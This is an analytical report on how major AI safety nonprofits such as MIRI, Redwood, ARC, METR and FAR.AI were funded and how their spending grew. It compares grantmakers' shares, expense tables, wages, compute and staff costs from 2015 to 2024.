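Open Philanthropy's 2024 awards to FAR.AI total $19.0 million at their latest amounts, equal to 82 per cent of FAR.AI's contributions that year. The list for 2024 shows nine payers, or ten with National Philanthropic Trust, so FAR.AI looks less dependent than it was. Such a list can make an organisation's funding look diverse even when one grantmaker recommended most of it.

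ARC had more varied funding. Open Philanthropy's two awards in 2022 totaled $1.5 million, about a third of ARC's revenue that year. METR's largest identified funder in 2024 was ARC.

Apollo received $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy, about 80 per cent of the total from grants whose amounts are known. If Apollo raised $7 million to $10.5 million by late 2024, as its staffing and reserves suggest, Open Philanthropy's true share was between 35 and 53 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a later grant to Apollo for software that monitors AI agents for scheming. Eleven grantees shared just over $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. The fund's industry backing is in tension with Apollo's rule against grants from organisations it evaluates.

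Coefficient Giving supplied over 70 per cent of the 2025 giving listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin expects its giving to reach $1 billion in 2026, but its share could fall below 60 per cent, mainly because Longview Philanthropy could move $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, could give $250 million. These forecasts are rough guesses. The Longview figure, for example, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year.

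### The FTX collapse and changes at the main funder

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022. ARC later said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reports that Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same amount, over two years, in the month of the bankruptcy. The equal amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX grant, but it described the award only as general support, so this could be a coincidence.

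FTX's collapse did not cause an obvious fall in these organisations' budgets. The combined revenue of MIRI, Redwood and ARC rose by 19 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and only Redwood spent less, by about 1 per cent. SFF's yearly total also rose, from $22.4 million to $31.7 million. The organisations might have grown faster with FTX's money, and smaller groups that relied on it may have fared much worse.

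Later changes in Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding are harder to measure. Longterm Wiki estimates that it committed about $50 million in 2024, compared with the bulletin's $400 million for 2025. FAR.AI's awards alone would make up 38 per cent of the $50 million, so that figure is probably too low or uses a narrower definition, and the apparent eightfold increase is unreliable.

FAR.AI's own awards are a better guide. They rose from $19.0 million in 2024 to $35.3 million in 2025, with $6.65 million in April and $28.7 million in September. If FAR.AI's announcement of "over $30 million" for 2025 counted both awards, it understated the total. The September award was at most 81 per cent of that total.

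MIRI's largest gift of early 2026 came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving.

The size of an award may also depend on how many people a funder has available to assess applications. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* questioned the idea that money must sit unused because grantmakers are short of time. The commenter said five organisations, including METR and Apollo, could each make good use of another $10 million, which is more than METR spent in 2024.

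### Whether funders paid for staff or compute

The larger grants that have a specific purpose usually fund staff or programmes. MIRI expected to spend most of its $3.75 million grant from 2017 on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff. If MIRI recorded the full grant in 2017, it made up 63 per cent of that year's revenue and accounts for more of the year's jump than cryptocurrency does.

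FAR.AI's 2025 awards are the clearest evidence that funders were paying for staff growth. The description of the September award lists expanding the technical research team first. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* describes the April award as funding for events and other work to build the field, "including associated staff and operational costs". The April award averages $3.3 million a year, compared with $900,000 for the 2024 award it followed.

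None of these descriptions mentions compute, although the "related costs" in FAR.AI's September award could include some. The grants that mention compute either were much smaller, such as the $400,100 for Ethan Perez's projects, or went to other groups, such as the Berkeley laboratory and Epoch AI.

Grantmakers' records are only weak evidence against compute as a cause of growth, because most of the money was for general support. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million in general support with no stated split between salaries, rent and compute, yet compute was one of Redwood's largest costs in 2024.

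Open Philanthropy's confidence in a group's work also affected the size of its grants. It gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it had strong reservations about the research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. For the 2020 grant, it said its view of the pros and cons was much the same as before. It set the amount by combining committee members' judgments and did not cite a larger payroll or a need for compute as the reason.

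## The organisations compared: growth, staff and compute

Grant records rarely show whether donors were paying for people or computers, so the organisations' spending is a better guide to why they grew. Five of the organisations file Form 990. MIRI was the only one in 2015, when it spent $1.7 million. In 2024 the five spent a total of $30.8 million, excluding ARC's $4.6 million grant to METR, which would otherwise be counted twice.

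The table shows yearly expenses in millions of dollars. The figures for MIRI, Redwood and METR are from ProPublica. FAR.AI's figures and most of ARC's are from Siviq. The last column converts each total to 2024 prices using the US consumer price index, which rose by 32 per cent from 2015 to 2024.

| Year | MIRI | Redwood | ARC | METR | FAR.AI | Total | Total in 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
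| 2015 | 1.7 | – | – | – | – | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2016 | 1.8 | – | – | – | – | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | 2.1 | – | – | – | – | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | – | – | – | – | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | – | – | – | – | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | – | – | – | – | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 2021 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 | – | – | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 1.4 | – | 0.01 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| 2023 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 6.3 | – | 2.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
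| 2024 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 30.8 | 30.8 |

Some rows differ slightly from their totals because of rounding.

Inflation explains little of the increase. Spending grew 18.6-fold in nine years, or 38 per cent a year. After inflation, it grew 14.1-fold, or 34 per cent a year. Adjusting for inflation matters more for MIRI, whose annual growth falls from 16.5 to 12.9 per cent. In 2024 prices, MIRI's 2024 budget was 30 per cent below its 2020 peak.

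### New organisations and the effect of Redwood's workspace

MIRI accounts for $4.9 million of the $29.1 million increase since 2015, or 17 per cent. The rest is spending by organisations that first filed a return in 2021 or later. MIRI accounted for all the growth in the table until 2020 but none after that, since it spent $1.2 million less in 2024 than at its peak. Redwood accounts for 60 per cent of the increase between 2020 and 2023.

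The total appears to level off in 2024, rising by only 8 per cent. Most of this slowdown comes from Redwood's separation from Constellation, its shared workspace. Removing the transfers to Constellation and the cost of running the workspace gives a very different rate of growth:

| Spending counted, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses except ARC's grant to METR | 28.5 | 30.8 | 8% |
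| Also excluding Redwood's transfers to Constellation | 23.7 | 30.1 | 27% |
| Also excluding Redwood's own spending on the workspace | 21.2 | 30.1 | 42% |

The 42 per cent in the last row is approximate because it depends on the estimate that the workspace took a third of Redwood's budget. If we include Constellation's spending in both years instead of leaving the workspace out, the combined total rose by about 40 per cent. This assumes that Constellation spent nearly $7 million in 2024, the annual rate that its first return suggests.

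### Wages and technology as shares of spending

The five organisations divided their money very differently in 2024. In this table, ARC's expenses exclude its grant to METR.

| 2024 | Wage bill | Share of expenses | Share excluding grants to others | Information technology line | Share excluding grants to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.31m | 66% | 69% | At most $0.11m | At most 2% |
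| ARC | $2.77m | 62% | 62% | $0.11m | 2% |
| METR | $4.08m | 50% | – | – | – |
| Redwood | $0.74m | 25% | 33% | $0.27m | 12% |
| FAR.AI | $2.01m | 23% | 28% | $1.93m | 27% |

ProPublica's summary of METR's return does not separate technology or grants from other costs.

The groups that mostly did theory or policy work spent the largest shares on wages, and the two that ran the most experiments on models spent the smallest. Technology spending accounts for only part of the gap. Excluding grants, FAR.AI's wage share was 41 percentage points below MIRI's. Its higher technology share accounts for about 25 of those points, and contractors, travel, catering and rent account for much of the rest. Redwood's wage share was 36 points below MIRI's. Its technology line accounts for only about 10 of those points, but it spent 28 per cent of its total on compute and model access from three named suppliers,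 enough to account for about 26.

Fuller expense tables show that the pattern already existed in 2022. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* lists no information technology spending for MIRI that year, although MIRI had just started a team focused on machine learning. MIRI's office expenses and depreciation together came to $127,549, or 2.4 per cent of its budget. According to Intellispect, ARC spent $21,709 on technology in 2022, or 1.5 per cent of its budget. Redwood spent $1.4 million, or 11 per cent.

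Technology spending was very concentrated, so an average across the field would be a poor estimate for a typical organisation. Redwood accounted for 98 per cent of the combined technology lines in 2022, and FAR.AI for 80 per cent of those available in 2024. The combined technology share in 2024 was at most 3.5 per cent for MIRI, ARC and Redwood, and 10.7 per cent when FAR.AI is included.

### Spending per employee

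Dividing expenses by the number of employees makes Redwood look about four times as expensive per person as ARC:

| 2024 | Employees | Expenses per employee | Excluding grants to others | Information forms filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 38 | $118,000 | $118,000 | 45 |
| MIRI | 28 | $232,000 | $222,000 | 6 |
| FAR.AI | 22 | $391,000 | $325,000 | 8 |
| Redwood | 6 | $487,000 | $374,000 | 15 |

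ARC's figure is far too low because its employee count includes the evaluations staff who left for METR in the spring. In 2023, before the split, ARC spent $224,000 per employee, almost the same as MIRI did in 2024.

The last column counts forms for payments to contractors and other non-employees, which roughly indicates how much each group relied on people outside its payroll. MIRI's IRS return shows about one form for every five employees, while Redwood filed more than two per employee. The forms miss many contractors because organisations generally don't file them for payments to corporations. FAR.AI filed only eight but paid almost $1 million in contractor fees.

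Adding contractor fees to wages, benefits and payroll taxes gives a better comparison, because the total doesn't depend on whether a group hires people as employees. Excluding grants to others, these labour costs made up 88 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2022 and, in 2024, 82 per cent of ARC's, 53 per cent of Redwood's and 45 per cent of FAR.AI's. So even with contractors included, the experimental groups spent much more on other things per dollar of labour.

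### Four explanations of the growth

Budgets may have grown because experiments need expensive compute, or because they need more engineers on higher pay. Donors may have had more money to give, or the organisations may have taken on new activities, such as workspaces, grantmaking, events and communications. These explanations can all be partly true, but each would affect the accounts differently.

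The table compares some categories of 2024 spending with the $29.1 million increase since 2015. It counts MIRI's 2015 spending on compute and the new activities as zero, which slightly favours both as explanations for the increase. The rows overlap because wages include pay for people who run events and communications.

| Category | 2024 spending | Share of the increase since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
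| Wages, all five organisations | $13.9m | 46% |
| Technology and known compute, excluding METR | $2.8m | 10% |
| METR's compute, upper limit | $3.2m | 11% |
| Workspaces, grantmaking, events and communications | $7.0m | 24% |

#### Compute

If compute drove the growth, technology spending should have grown faster than other costs, and groups that bought little compute should have grown slowly. FAR.AI's large technology spending and Redwood's compute bill fit this explanation. MIRI is a counterexample, since it grew by 36 per cent a year to 2020 with no sign of a large compute bill. ARC is another, since its technology spending rose from $732 in 2021, according to Siviq, to $110,760 in 2024, but was still only 2.5 per cent of its expenses excluding the grant to METR.

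Compute accounts for roughly a tenth of the combined growth, or a fifth if METR's compute spending was at the upper limit. That limit is probably far too high. If METR spent as much on technology relative to wages as ARC did, it spent only about $160,000 on technology.

METR's upper limit matters more over a shorter period. Combined expenses rose by $11.2 million from 2022 to 2024. The known technology lines account for 9 per cent of that increase, but adding METR's upper limit would raise the share to 37 per cent. METR's full expense table would show how much of the recent growth was for compute.

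Free compute cannot rescue this explanation. Most of it does not appear in the organisations' expenses, so it cannot have made those expenses grow.

#### More engineers, and higher pay

The first half of this explanation fits well. Wages account for 46 per cent of the increase since 2015, or about half if benefits and payroll taxes are included. The combined wage bill rose by 50 per cent between 2022 and 2024, from $9.3 million to $13.9 million, even though Redwood's fell by $4.3 million. MIRI, Redwood and ARC had 78 employees in 2022. Those three and FAR.AI had 94 in 2024, and METR's pay list adds at least five people who had not come from ARC that year. These counts are only a rough measure of size.

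There is much less evidence that experimental work required higher pay. The highest salaries in these returns were at MIRI, which paid Edward Kmett and later Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year. In 2022, ARC paid Mark Xu, a theory researcher, $365,792, and only one of the technical staff on Redwood's list earned more. ARC's best-paid employee in 2024 was its president, Jacob Hilton, at $328,284. ARC said in its return that his pay had not risen when he moved from research to running the organisation.

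Individuals' pay did not rise much either. Redwood paid Buck Shlegeris between $272,000 and $274,000 each year from 2022 to 2024, according to ProPublica, while prices rose by 7 per cent. Tao Lin received $295,571 from Redwood in 2022 and $268,462 from ARC and METR combined in 2024. These examples cover only a few people, whose titles may not reflect what they did, but they suggest that wage bills grew mostly because the organisations hired more staff.

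#### More money from donors

Income rose before spending, as we would expect if money was the main constraint. Combined revenue rose from $7.8 million in 2020 to $39.9 million in 2021. Expenses were $9.3 million in 2021, then doubled in 2022 and reached three times the 2021 level in 2023.

This is weak evidence, however, because a nonprofit normally has to raise money before it can spend it, whatever it wants the money for.

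From 2021 to 2024 the five organisations took in $130.0 million, excluding ARC's grant to METR, and spent $88.1 million. They ended 2024 with $52.9 million in net assets, equal to 21 months of spending at that year's rate, though donors had restricted a large part of it. MIRI had its highest income in 2021, then cut its spending by 22 per cent in 2022. Redwood began 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets and spent $2.9 million that year.

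Donors made the growth possible. But MIRI's and Redwood's budgets fell while they still had large reserves, so the organisations' plans and their ability to find work worth funding must have mattered too.

#### Activities other than research

FAR.AI spent $4.6 million on events, grants and its workspace in 2024, according to Siviq. MIRI spent $1.8 million on outreach, and Redwood's last transfer to Constellation was $0.7 million. These total $7.0 million, or 23 per cent of the five organisations' combined expenses.

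The share was already about the same in 2022, when Constellation probably cost Redwood $4.3 million and MIRI spent $0.2 million on outreach, so these activities grew about as fast as the total between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 the share was at least 29 per cent, mostly because of the large transfer to Constellation. These activities probably explain more of the growth since 2015 than compute does.

Activities other than research explain most of some organisations' growth. Research accounts for at most half of the growth in FAR.AI's budget, which tripled, and MIRI's outreach grew while its research shrank. ARC and METR are the main exceptions. Both spent nearly all their money on research or evaluations and the staff who supported that work, and together they made up 41 per cent of the combined total in 2024.

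The figures therefore support only part of the common explanation. Experimental work led to many more staff and contractors, and at Redwood and FAR.AI it also required a lot of compute, but much of the growth was unrelated to experiments.

### Pay at AI companies and the size of the field

Salaries could become a larger cause of growth if nonprofits try to compete with AI companies. Redwood's critics estimated in 2023 that a research engineer earned $200,000 to $500,000 at a company. Redwood, METR and ARC mostly paid their named technical staff in the lower half of that range in 2024, while FAR.AI's research scientist and research engineer each received about $135,000. Apollo estimated that its own salaries were a tenth to a half of what leading AI companies paid, which implies a wider gap.

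If Apollo's most favourable figure applied to all five US organisations, matching company pay would have doubled their wage bills and raised their combined 2024 spending from $30.8 million to $44.7 million, with no additional staff. The two estimates are from 2023, so they may understate what companies pay now.

The five organisations are a small part of AI safety as a whole. The *AI safety funder bulletin* put Coefficient Giving's public grants at about $400 million in 2025, over 70 per cent of the giving it listed. That implies total giving of up to $570 million, about 18 times what the five spent in 2024. The bulletin forecast that Coefficient Giving would give $1 billion in 2026, about 60 per cent of the total, which implies total giving of roughly $1.7 billion.

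Those totals are not comparable with yearly expenses because they cover policy and other work as well as technical research, and they count multi-year awards in full. FAR.AI's two awards from 2025 came to $35.3 million, more than all five organisations spent in 2024.

The same problem arises when converting giving into staff numbers. At MIRI's and FAR.AI's 2024 spending per employee, $570 million would pay for 1,500 to 2,500 people for a year. It probably supported fewer people in 2025, because much of the money was for later years.

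### How the choice of organisations changes the result

Five organisations are few enough that leaving one out can change the growth rate a great deal:

| Organisations counted | 2021 expenses | 2024 expenses | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $9.3m | $30.8m | 49% |
| Without FAR.AI | $9.3m | $22.2m | 34% |
| Without Redwood | $7.0m | $27.8m | 59% |
| Without MIRI | $2.5m | $24.3m | 113% |
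| MIRI only | $6.8m | $6.5m | −1.5% |

The rate without MIRI is especially unreliable, because 2021 was a low base for both ARC and Redwood.

The choice of organisations also affects how important compute appears. Including the Center for AI Safety would make it look more important, though the Center's advocacy and other programmes would also enter the total. Its cluster cost about $2.8 million in 2023, as much as the combined technology and known compute spending of MIRI, ARC, Redwood and FAR.AI in 2024. Including Constellation would make compute look less important, because it took in $12.6 million in 2024 and mainly ran a workspace. Apollo would add an estimated $3.1 million to $4.6 million for 2024, mostly for staff.

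University groups are also missing, because they file no tax returns of their own. CHAI's roughly $3 million a year, by the Redwood critics' count, was slightly more than Redwood spent in 2024, and Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory has about $860,000 a year for compute alone. Including such groups would probably raise compute's share of spending, because a university laboratory can run experiments with PhD students, who cost much less than engineers at a nonprofit.

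Choosing organisations that were still active in 2024 also exaggerates growth. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that worked partly on AI risk, was active in 2015 and closed in April 2024. Ought, a US nonprofit that studied how language models could help people reason, moved its main product, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023. Including both would raise the early totals and add little or nothing by the end of 2024, so the combined growth rate would be lower than 38 per cent a year.
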